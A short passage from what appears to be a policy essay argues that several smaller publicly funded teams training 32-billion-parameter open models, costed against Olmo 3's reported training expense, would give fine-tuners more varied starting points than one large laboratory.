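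A smaller programme might do more to widen the range of viewpoints. At Olmo 3's reported cost, $175 million would pay for the main training of about 60 models with 32 billion parameters, though not for the research, staff and data. Even a few publicly funded teams in different countries, each choosing its own training texts and filters, would give fine-tuners more varied starting points than one large laboratory. Their models would be weaker than the best commercial ones, so people who want the most capable assistant would probably ignore them.
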